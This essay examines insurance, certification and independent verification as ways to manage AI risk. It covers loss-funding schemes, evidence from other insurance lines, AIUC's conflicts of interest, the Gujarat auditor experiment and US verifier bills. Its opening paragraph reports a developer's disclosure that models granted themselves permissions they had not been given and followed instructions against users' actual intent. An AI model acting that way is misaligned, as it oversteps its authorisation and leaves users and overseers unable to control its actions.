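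In its 2026 stock offering, Anthropic told investors that models had been seen "granting themselves permissions they had not been given". It also warned that agents may follow their instructions to the letter in ways "contrary to the user's actual intent", and that developers can't fully control any given output. Lawyers writing in Bloomberg Law cite these disclosures as a guide to the losses that other companies should check their own policies for. They give no figure for Anthropic's insurance limits or premiums, so their article doesn't show how much of the risk an insurer has accepted.

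Investors reportedly ordered six times as many shares as Anthropic offered. The warnings and the shortage of cover may have affected the price, but they didn't deter buyers. A developer in that position has little financial need for a discount on a $50 million policy, though it might still buy the policy to reassure regulators and investors.

Insurers could also penalize bad practice. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a new White House AI task force, suggested that this could help enforce the industry's voluntary agreement on controls. If employees reported a safety problem internally under the agreement, an insurer could in some circumstances refuse to pay claims under the company's directors and officers policy. Executives care about that policy because it protects their own money. But the threat could backfire by giving executives a reason to prevent employees from writing reports that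 might void the cover.

Trout and colleagues suggest several ways to make much larger sums available, though they describe their ideas as preliminary. One is for the leading developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, and cover each other's catastrophic losses. Another is to copy the American system for nuclear accidents, in which private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government comes after that.

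Such a system would make safety work far more valuable to the industry. In the example of the $10 billion disaster, insurers would bear $500 million and the developers as a group $9.5 billion. Halving the one-in-1,000 risk would be worth $250,000 a year to the insurers and $4.75 million to the developers, which adds up to the full $5 million. If five developers shared their part of the loss equally, the one that did the work would gain $950,000 a year. The other four would together gain $3.8 million a year, which would give them a reason to insist that it do the work.

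AI developers may not agree to share liability this way. The nuclear industry spreads $13 billion of liability over roughly 95 reactors, or about $137 million each. Five AI developers sharing the same amount would owe $2.6 billion each, possibly because of a competitor's mistake.

Investors could supply some of the money through catastrophe bonds. They put the full amount in a trust and earn a high return, but lose some or all of their money if the disaster happens. The cost is a serious problem for very rare events. If investors wanted an extra 5 percent a year, $10 billion of cover would cost $500 million a year, for a risk with an expected loss of $10 million. Trout and colleagues note that these bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cover in the cyber market.

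Some industry officials want the US government to provide a backstop for AI liability. Trout and colleagues support one if developers and insurers bear the first layers of loss and the government gets something in return, such as security requirements or a share of premiums. They say that the federal backstop for terrorism insurance is a plain subsidy, and that there is evidence it has created moral hazard. The same could happen with AI. If the government covered all losses above $50 million without charge, the developer in the example would no longer risk its $2 billion in assets. The insurer's $25,000 a year would be the only private money that depended on halving the risk.

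## Whether insurers have reduced harm in other lines of insurance

Even a discount that covers the cost of safety work reduces harm only if policyholders do the work and it prevents losses. Insurers in older lines have rewarded precautions for decades, and losses in some of those lines have fallen substantially. But an insurer can cut its claims by making clients safer or by turning away risky ones, and turning them away only moves the losses elsewhere.

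### Cyber insurance

Trout and colleagues argue that good cyber insurers do reduce losses, and their main evidence is how widely American insurers' results differ. They used National Association of Insurance Commissioners figures on the 20 largest cyber insurance groups. From 2018 to 2024, the quarter of groups with the lowest loss ratios stayed more than 20 percent below the market, and 29 percent below on average. The gap between the best and worst quarters of the groups grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks were surging.

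Insurers' choice of customers can produce a gap this large even if no insurer prevents any attacks. Suppose 1,000 careful companies each have a 1 percent chance of an attack in a year, and 1,000 careless ones each have a 4 percent chance. Every attack costs $250,000, and every company pays a $10,000 premium. An insurer that accepts only the careful companies collects $10 million and pays for 10 attacks, a loss ratio of 25 percent. The insurer left with the careless ones pays for 40 attacks, a loss ratio of 100 percent. The gap is 75 points, but the total would be 50 attacks however the companies were divided between the insurers. If attacks then rise by half for everyone, the gap widens to more than 110 points, so selection could also explain why the real gap grew in 2020.

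Luck probably accounts for some of the gap too, because each quarter of the 20 groups contains only five. Suppose 20 equally skilled insurers each collect $100 million in premiums and expect 120 claims averaging $500,000. If the standard deviation of a claim's cost is three times the average, chance alone typically moves an insurer's loss ratio by about 17 points a year. Each year, the five lowest loss ratios would then average about 40 points below the five highest.

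Staying near the top for years is better evidence of an insurer's skill. Trout and colleagues name Corvus and Beazley, which report low loss ratios and sell security help with their policies. The researchers say accurate pricing alone can't explain the spread in loss ratios, and credit the choice of clients, required security controls and advice. Their data can't show how much each contributed.

The German evidence has a similar weakness. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses from a 2025 report by Allianz Commercial, which sells cyber insurance. Over four years, cyber losses rose by about 70 percent among insured companies and by about 250 percent across the economy. Insurers may have had safer clients by the end of the period because they had begun to refuse companies with poor security.

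To see how much selection this would take, suppose that a careful company loses an average of €4,000 a year and a careless one €16,000. If half of the insured companies are careful, the average loss among insured companies is €10,000. Losses then rise by 250 percent for every company, to €14,000 and €56,000. If 93 percent of insured companies are now careful, the average is about €17,000, a rise of only 70 percent, even though insurance has prevented no losses. Going from 50 to 93 percent careful clients in four years would be a drastic change, so some of the German difference may well be real improvement. Following the same companies before and after they bought cover, alongside similar companies that never did, would give a much clearer answer.

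Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurers reduce harm by improving security. One reason is that insurance can encourage crime. Suppose a gang locks a manufacturer's files and demands $1 million, and restoring the files without the gang's help would cost $3 million. The insurer saves $2 million by paying. If the gang then uses the money to attack two more companies, and each loses $1.5 million, the payment has raised total losses from $3 million to $4 million. This is true even though the manufacturer may by then have excellent security and its insurer an excellent loss ratio.

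Insurers have also sometimes helped clients hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. If an investigation finds that a company ignored a known flaw, the company's lawyers have good reason to keep the report secret, so other companies with the same flaw don't hear about it.

Competition also weakens cyber insurers' influence, because clients can move to an insurer with fewer requirements. Trout and colleagues think the ransomware surge might have been milder if reinsurers and regulators had pressed for minimum requirements sooner. Cyber insurers also pass about half of their premiums to reinsurers, so they may keep only part of the saving when they prevent a claim.

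CSIS says that cyber underwriters' requirements determined what corporate security looked like in practice, but also that the market matured without the means of verification that would have let underwriters "discipline risk rather than merely price it". These claims are hard to reconcile unless underwriters got companies to adopt controls on paper but seldom learned how well the controls worked.

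### The Closed Claims Project

Anesthesia has the most encouraging record. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists set up the Closed Claims Project. It collects insurers' confidential files on closed claims, looks for recurring causes, and turns the findings into recommended practice.

Pooling insurers' files matters because serious anesthesia accidents are rare. For example, a breathing tube placed in the gullet instead of the windpipe can starve a patient's brain of oxygen before anyone notices. A hospital might see this once in many years and blame one doctor. Someone who reads files from dozens of insurers can see that it keeps happening, and that a monitor measuring exhaled carbon dioxide would have revealed the mistake.

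Trout and colleagues report that deaths from anesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Over the same period, the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56 percent to 32 percent. Anesthesiologists' premiums also fell, both in dollars and relative to other doctors' premiums, although the average payment per paid claim rose.

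The share of claims involving death or brain damage is the weakest of these figures, because it can fall just because minor claims increase. If 56 out of 100 claims in the 1970s were for death or brain damage, adding 75 minor claims would cut the share to 32 percent without any drop in the number of severe ones. The fall in deaths is much better evidence that patients were safer, but it doesn't show why. The project began only in the mid-1980s, so some of the fall probably came before it, and drugs, equipment and training were improving anyway. The comparison with other doctors helps, because they worked under the same courts and also benefited from medical progress, yet their premiums did not fall as far. Trout and colleagues say that the project and the mutual insurers are "widely regarded" as a major driver of the improvement, which seems fair as long as "major" doesn't mean that they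 caused most of it.

Individual doctors had only a weak financial incentive to take care. *Liability and Liability Insurance* (2014) describes malpractice policies with high limits and no deductibles, and says insurers made limited use of a doctor's past claims in setting prices. A careless doctor could therefore cost an insurer a great deal and pay little more the next year. Insurers did charge lower premiums to anesthesiologists who adopted the recommended practices, but the project probably contributed most by showing them which practices prevented deaths.

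### Drivers and employers

Many car insurers offer discounts to drivers who let a phone app or a device in the car record how fast they drive, how hard they brake and when they travel. Drivers who expect a bad score have less reason to accept, so monitored drivers were probably safer before the monitoring started. Simply comparing their claims with those of unmonitored drivers would therefore overstate how much monitoring reduces claims.

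Suppose 1,000 drivers who join such a programme had 40 accidents in the year before and have 30 in the year after, while 1,000 who decline have 60 in each year. The joiners have 30 fewer accidents than the others after joining, but they already had 20 fewer before, so safer driving explains at most 10 of the difference. If the joiners go back to 40 accidents a year when the device is removed, the insurer has learned which drivers are safe but hasn't made them permanently safer. A seller of live monitoring for AI agents, such as Harbor, would need the same comparison to show that its software prevents losses.

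Insurers have better evidence from crash ratings, but those work mainly by changing the cars.

American employers generally have to buy workers' compensation insurance, which pays for injuries at work regardless of who was at fault. Under experience rating, insurers adjust each employer's premium to its own claims. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* reports direct evidence that this has improved safety, especially at larger firms. Trout and colleagues write that injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945 as technology and safety practices improved, and they give insurers' inspectors some of the credit.

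Experience rating, which bases premiums on past claims, rewards safety less at small firms because their claims are mostly chance. If 3 in every 100 workers are injured each year, a firm with 5,000 workers has about 150 injuries. If it prevents a fifth of them, its insurer sees about 30 fewer claims and can lower the premium. A firm with 10 workers expects one injury every three years or so, and could halve its risk without the insurer noticing. Most buyers of AI cover resemble the small firm, since few will have even one claim in a typical year. Experience rating therefore gives them little reward for safety, so a discount for safety has to depend on tests or audits instead.

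### Insurers as private regulators

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, two American law professors, made the case for insurers as regulators in the Michigan Law Review (2012), and the Cato Institute article is a condensed version. They argue that government agencies can inspect only a small sample of what companies do, and that agency staff earn no more for preventing accidents. Courts learn only what the two sides in a lawsuit choose to show them. An insurer, by contrast, has data on thousands of clients, and once it has collected the premium, it gains from every loss it prevents.

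Competition should push insurers to look for cheap precautions. If a $1,000 alarm prevents $3,000 of expected losses, an insurer can require the alarm, cut the client's premium by $2,000 and keep the remaining $1,000. The client also gains $1,000 after paying for the alarm. If the insurer offers a discount instead, clients will install the alarm if it costs them less than it saves and can decline otherwise. A government rule that applied to everyone would force them all to buy it.

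Car insurers can reward precautions that also protect other people, as fire insurers can with fire-resistant houses. Ben-Shahar and Logue give the example of Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so it also deters them from stealing cars without it. Insurers often cut premiums by 20 percent for cars that have it.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, disagree. They think most of what insurers do about safety only offsets the moral hazard that insurance creates. Suppose a company would have 10 accidents a year without insurance. With full cover it takes less care and has 14. Its insurer then inspects the premises and makes it pay part of each loss, which brings the number down to 11. Ben-Shahar and Logue could say that the insurer prevented three accidents, but Abraham and Schwarcz would answer that the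 company still has one more than it would without insurance. They think insurers face formidable obstacles to pushing risk below the uninsured level, and that lawmakers who want to make insurance compulsory to control gun violence, cyberattacks or harm from AI expect too much of it.

One obstacle is that competitors benefit from safety research they didn't pay for, a problem an insurer-funded AI institute would also face. Other critics suggest that insurers may want some risk to persist, because nobody buys insurance against something that no longer happens. Ben-Shahar and Logue would reply that cheaper cover attracts new customers.

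Whether insurance reduces harm depends partly on how careful a company would be without it. If a startup with $1 million in assets could cause $20 million of harm, a policy that requires it to limit what its AI agent can do may well make it safer than it would be uninsured. A bank that could pay the $20 million itself already has a strong reason to be careful, and insurance may weaken that reason. Abraham and Schwarcz's argument is therefore more persuasive for large, solvent companies than for small ones.

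Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* lists seven insurer activities. Insurers set prices according to risk, choose whom to cover, write the policy terms, handle claims, help clients prevent losses, study and teach safer practices, and work with public regulators. The anesthesia project is mainly research and education, while a discount for an AI certificate is risk-based pricing, so the project's success is only weak evidence that the discount would reduce harm.

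### Which conditions AI insurance meets

Insurers seem to have reduced harm most when they had plenty of data on losses, their clients could control the causes of those losses, and those clients had to buy insurance.

| Line | Loss data | Clients' control over the cause | Must clients buy cover? | Evidence that harm fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' compensation | Long records, pooled | High | Generally, by law | Fairly good, mostly for large firms |
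| Anesthesia | Pooled claim files | High | Often, to work in a hospital | Good that deaths fell, weaker on why |
| Cyber | Mostly kept private until recently | Partial, since attackers adapt | No, though some contracts require it | Weak; selection could explain much of it |
| AI | Very little | Partial | No | None yet |

This pattern is suggestive at best, because it rests on a few lines of insurance that differ in many other ways. But each condition plausibly matters. Without data, an insurer doesn't know which precautions to reward. If clients can't control the cause of the harm, rewarding them won't reduce it. And if insurance is optional, careless clients can avoid the insurer's demands by not buying it.

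Compulsory cover gives insurers considerable power in shipping. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude, and Iran's exports fell sharply, according to CSIS. Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually did the same.

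AI insurers lack the loss data, but they could get it sooner than cyber insurers did. Major cyber insurers didn't form a company to pool their data, CyberAcuView, until 2021. Trout and colleagues point out that AI records are often less sensitive than records of security breaches, because a chatbot's rate of invented answers doesn't help an attacker or expose anyone's personal details. Collecting the data will still be difficult, since an AI agent can keep running normally while giving plausible wrong answers, and these failures may go unnoticed and unreported.

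The retailer controls only some of the causes of loss. It can add safeguards to its customer-service agent, much as an anesthesiologist can use a better monitor, but it can't repair the underlying model, and criminals who attack the agent will adapt to its defences. An insurer is therefore more likely to reduce wrong refunds than faults that start with the model provider or attacks.

No general law requires companies that use AI to insure against the harm it causes. Some customers may demand cover in their contracts, and CSIS notes that businesses routinely refuse suppliers who can't prove they are insured. But a company that sells directly to consumers faces no such demand. If an insurer asks it to fix its AI agent before covering it, the company can refuse and go uninsured.

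## Conflicts of interest when one firm sets the standard, tests and insures

Without past claims to study, AI insurers depend on the honesty of whoever tests the systems they cover. AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and arranges insurance for the companies that pass. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, presents the certificate and the insurance as parts of one business. In *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025), an interview with Orrick, a law firm that helped develop AIUC-1, he said both "sit between" AI agent companies and their customers to create confidence.

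### Who pays AIUC

| Step | AIUC's part | Other firms' part | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Writes and revises AIUC-1 | Companies give technical advice | Unclear |
| Accreditation | Approves the auditors | Auditors apply | Unclear |
| Tests | Runs them, then repeats them quarterly | None | AI vendor |
| Audit | None | Auditor collects evidence and writes the report | AI vendor, which chooses the auditor |
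| Certificate | Issues it | None | AI vendor |
| Insurance | Sets price and terms | Partner insurer pays claims | AI vendor pays the premium, and the insurer pays AIUC a commission |

The payments for insurance are the hardest to confirm. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer and that partners, including Beazley, issue the policies and pay the claims. It says AIUC keeps a commission on the premiums and may also earn a contingent commission, which is extra pay when claims are low. Mindgard attributes the arrangement to unnamed media reports.

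Other evidence supports most of this account. The consultancy Milliman explains that managing general agents have to work with an insurer because they generally can't issue policies on their own authority. AIUC's founders said on The Cognitive Revolution that the firm would earn more when its insurers made a profit. The size of the commissions and Beazley's role seem to be unconfirmed.

AIUC also has ties to companies whose products it judges and to a developer of models those products use. According to Mindgard, UiPath and ElevenLabs gave technical advice on the standard. Both later earned certificates under requirements they had helped to shape. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, invested in AIUC's first funding round. Standards bodies commonly consult the industry they cover, and these ties don't show that AIUC favoured anyone.

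### The comparison with credit ratings

Security researcher Zack Korman has argued that AIUC's combination of roles creates a conflict of interest at every step. Lenny Zeltser reports this argument in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* and compares the arrangement to that of credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and Zeltser says this contributed to inflated ratings.

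Research on rating agencies gives the comparison some support. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies from 2011. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one agency that both judged the same complex debt products. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with new business, and the gap predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

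The comparison with credit rating agencies fits AIUC's auditors better than AIUC itself. A bond issuer that disliked one agency's rating could go to another, and a vendor can similarly look for an easier auditor. Zeltser notes that auditors compete for repeat business. Schellman says it works only as an assessor, with no "upselling or conflicts of interest", but a vendor can still hire a different auditor next year. Only AIUC issues AIUC-1 certificates, so a vendor can't threaten to get one elsewhere.

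But AIUC still has a reason to be lenient, because a new standard needs well-known companies to adopt it. If a well-known customer's agent fails a quarterly retest, AIUC could withdraw the certificate or allow another month for repairs, during which the insurer would cover an agent that failed its test. Mindgard found no published rule on repairs or grace periods, so outsiders can't tell whether AIUC gives well-known customers more time than obscure ones.

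AIUC's two businesses could also conflict after a loss. Managing general agents often handle claims as well as sales, though it isn't clear whether AIUC does. If it does, and a certified AI agent pays out $400,000 in wrong refunds, AIUC might have to decide whether the vendor kept the safeguards it promised. If AIUC refused the claim because a safeguard never worked, it would be admitting that its certificate was wrong.

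### How much AIUC loses when an agent fails

AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC directly. The company told Reinsurance News that tying the price and availability of cover to audit results "aligns incentives for builders, buyers and insurers". The rating agencies had no such stake in the bonds they rated. The strength of AIUC's incentive to be strict depends on how much of each loss it bears.

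Suppose AIUC has 100 insured clients that each pay a $200,000 premium. It receives 15 percent of the premiums as commission, or $3 million, plus 20 percent of any profit its partner insurer makes. It also earns $50,000 per client from certification after costs, or $5 million in all. These figures are invented because the real ones aren't public.

| | Normal year | Claims 10% higher | One extra $50 million claim |
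|---|---|---|---|
| Premiums | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Claims | $12 million | $13.2 million | $62 million |
| Costs, including AIUC's commission | $7 million | $7 million | $7 million |
| Insurer's result before sharing profit | $1 million | –$0.2 million | –$49 million |
| AIUC's share of profit | $200,000 | $0 | $0 |
| AIUC's total income | $8.2 million | $8 million | $8 million |

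AIUC loses the same $200,000, about 2 percent of its income, whether claims rise by 10 percent or the insurer suffers disastrous losses. Some contracts carry an insurer's losses forward, so AIUC might also go without a profit share for several years, but it would not have to pay any of the $50 million.

A weak agent might have expected claims of $240,000 a year instead of the usual $120,000. If AIUC certifies it and the insurer charges the normal premium, the insurer can expect to lose $110,000 a year on that client. AIUC earns $80,000 from the certificate and the commission, while its share of profit falls by $22,000, for a net gain of $58,000. AIUC would have to bear about 73 percent of the insurer's loss before certifying the agent became unprofitable.

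The best argument for AIUC's position is that an insurer that kept losing money would eventually end the partnership, and AIUC's certificates would probably lose much of their value. If certifying the weak agent raised the chance of losing a year's income by more than 0.7 percentage points, AIUC would be better off rejecting it. But rating agencies also depended on their reputations, and they still inflated ratings. Claims can also take years to arrive, well after AIUC has collected its fees.

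According to Mindgard, companies certified by AIUC don't have to buy its insurance. If a certified company doesn't buy it and its agent fails, AIUC bears no insurance loss, only damage to its reputation.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict, since the regulator recertified each audit team every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certification.

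The plants still chose and paid their auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so auditors working for the lower price were probably skipping some measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants, starting in 2009. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system with four parts:

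1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning the plant, typically within about 10 days.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

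The researchers also rechecked some of the 240 plants under the old system, where 29 percent of audits falsely reported readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Under the new system, the share of false reports was 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent, lower.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The improvement remained when the researchers compared the same firm's work in the two groups, so the new system changed how firms behaved and didn't just attract more honest ones. Plants audited under the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

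The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all four. The researchers found some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year, but they didn't randomise that part separately. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries. Gujarat's plants were legally required to have audits and could face closure, whereas an AI vendor that dislikes its auditor can go without a certificate.

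Even so, accreditation may not keep AI auditors honest. All the auditors in the Gujarat experiment were certified, and nearly a third of their audits under the old system contained a false pass.

### Remedies for auditors' conflicts

An outside body could accredit AIUC-1's auditors, as ANAB does for firms that certify companies against ISO 42001. AIUC would then have less power over the people who check its clients' evidence. But the vendor would still choose the auditor, and AIUC would still run the tests.

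Vendors could pay a flat fee into a central fund that assigns testers at random and pays other testers to repeat some of the tests. If 100 vendors each paid $100,000, repeating 20 tests at $20,000 each would cost $400,000, or 4 percent of the fees. Repeating a test is easier for AI than for smoke emissions, because a second tester can put new questions to the same model version a few days later. Anthropic has also proposed pooled funding for evaluators of advanced AI and safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*.

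A voluntary fund would probably attract the vendors that least need it. Unless reinsurers or large customers required its results, a careless vendor would keep choosing its own auditor. Insurers could also pay for the fund themselves, as they do for IIHS.

After accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put auditors of American public companies under a private, nonprofit board that decides who may audit, investigates auditors and fines them. A similar standards board could set AIUC-1's pass marks and rule on failed retests instead of AIUC, which would become one tester among several. Outside panels already vote on UL's standards.

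Companies still choose and pay their financial auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

Partner insurers could publish how many claims they receive from certified and uncertified clients. This would eventually show if a certificate was worthless, but an insurer with a few hundred clients might need years to collect enough claims to compare the two groups.

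Test scores could reveal lenient testing before any claims come in. In Gujarat, false pollution reports clustered just under the legal limit. If the pass mark for an AI agent were 95 percent and half of all certified agents scored between 95 and 96, an insurer should ask whether the testers had stopped testing as soon as each agent passed. Developers who fixed their agents until they barely passed would produce a similar cluster, so the insurer would need to retest some of those agents to tell the difference. AIUC could publish its pass marks, scores and failure rates now.

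### Independent verification organisations

American lawmakers have begun writing rules for independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government licenses or approves to check AI systems. Fathom, which developed the idea, says the approach keeps the builder, the tester and the standard-setter separate. An arrangement like AIUC's, in which one firm writes the standard and tests against it, wouldn't fit that description.

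| Scheme | Status | Who must take part | What passing earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Pending in the US House | The very largest AI developers | Compliance with the law |
| Connecticut pilot | Passed in May 2026 | Nobody | Supporting evidence in civil lawsuits |
| California SB 813 | Signed on 9 September 2026 | Nobody | Evidence in court that is relevant but not conclusive |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. The department could also order assessments to reproduce earlier findings, similar to the engineers' checks in Gujarat. The bill went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's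 *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The bill would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether they are. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. For a separate annual audit of whether developers follow their own safety plans, the bill would ban fees that depend on the result and any financial interest between auditor and developer.

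However, the developer would still choose its verifier. Licensed verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except when their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Verifiers might refuse to work without some protection, since one lawsuit over a disaster could bankrupt them. But a verifier that missed a risk leading to a $1 billion loss would probably risk little more than its licence and reputation.

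Connecticut's pilot lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five verifiers, and a University of Connecticut institute will evaluate the results, according to Fathom. The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) moved the pilot from its main AI bill, SB 5, to a broader bill, HB 5222. Passing a verifier's assessment can help a company in court, which gives the company another reason to look for a lenient verifier. The university's evaluators could check for leniency by repeating a sample of the assessments.

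According to the legislative record, Governor Gavin Newsom approved California's SB 813 on 9 September, and it became Chapter 179 of the state's 2026 laws. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the same date and chapter number, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. However, the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* says that the bill failed this session.

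The essay may mistakenly describe an earlier version of the law, which would have protected companies from lawsuits if they met an approved body's standards. The signed law contains no such protection. It gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for approving verifiers, and companies don't have to use a verifier. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

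Under SB 813, the agency must consider whether a verifier avoids fees that depend on the result. Avoiding such fees removes the most obvious incentive to pass a client, but the verifier still has the incentive that mattered in Gujarat, because a company that fails can hire someone else the next year. In 2008, New York's attorney general persuaded rating agencies to make a similar change and take payment upfront.

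### Compulsory insurance instead of verifiers

The Institute for Law & AI objects to verifiers that developers select and pay, and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated the danger would lose its own money, while a verifier that made the same mistake would still collect its fee. For example, if an insurer covered $1 billion and put the yearly chance of a total loss at 0.1 percent when the true chance was 0.2 percent, it would undercharge by $1 million a year.

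Rare disasters weaken that discipline. An insurer that underprices a disaster with a true chance of 0.2 percent a year has a 98 percent chance of going 10 years without the loss. Meanwhile, it would look profitable, and its low prices would attract developers away from more careful competitors. If cover were compulsory, regulators would therefore need to check that insurers could pay, and to stop developers from choosing an insurer simply because it asked few questions.

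Insurers would still need verifiers to check what AI their clients run. The main advantage of the institute's proposal may be that insurers would pick the tester, since they have more reason than developers to pick a strict one.

The advantage would be smaller if the insurer delegated the work to a managing general agent with little money at risk. In the invented figures above, AIUC gained by certifying a weak AI agent even though its partner insurer lost. A law requiring insurance would need to make whoever judges the risk bear a large share of it, or at least make the insurer repeat some of the tests itself.

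Compulsory cover would suit ordinary harms, such as wrong refunds or bad financial advice, much better than catastrophes, which could cost far more than the limits insurers now offer.

### Shared funders and authors

Several of the organisations that recommend outside audits or insurance for AI have financial ties to one another. AIUC and Fathom both help fund AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits of leading AI developers, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, is the lead author of the *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal. Two AIUC employees are co-authors of that proposal, and four are co-authors of the July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues.

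Fathom has an even wider reach. It paid for the CSIS study that recommends licensed verifiers, and the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source. Fathom says it accepts no corporate donations, so it may not profit from the policy, but it has spent two years promoting the policy.

These ties are mostly public and don't make the arguments wrong. The groups also disagree, since Fathom wants licensed verifiers and the Institute for Law & AI wants compulsory insurance. But the same recommendation from AIUC, AVERI and CSIS doesn't amount to three independent opinions. AIUC would also gain from compulsory insurance, and its employee Trout has written for the institute that proposes it.

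At least one critic has a commercial interest too, since Mindgard's testing competes for the same budgets. The Gujarat researchers are the most clearly independent of the dispute, because they finished their work years before anyone sold insurance for AI agents and their funders included the US National Science Foundation.
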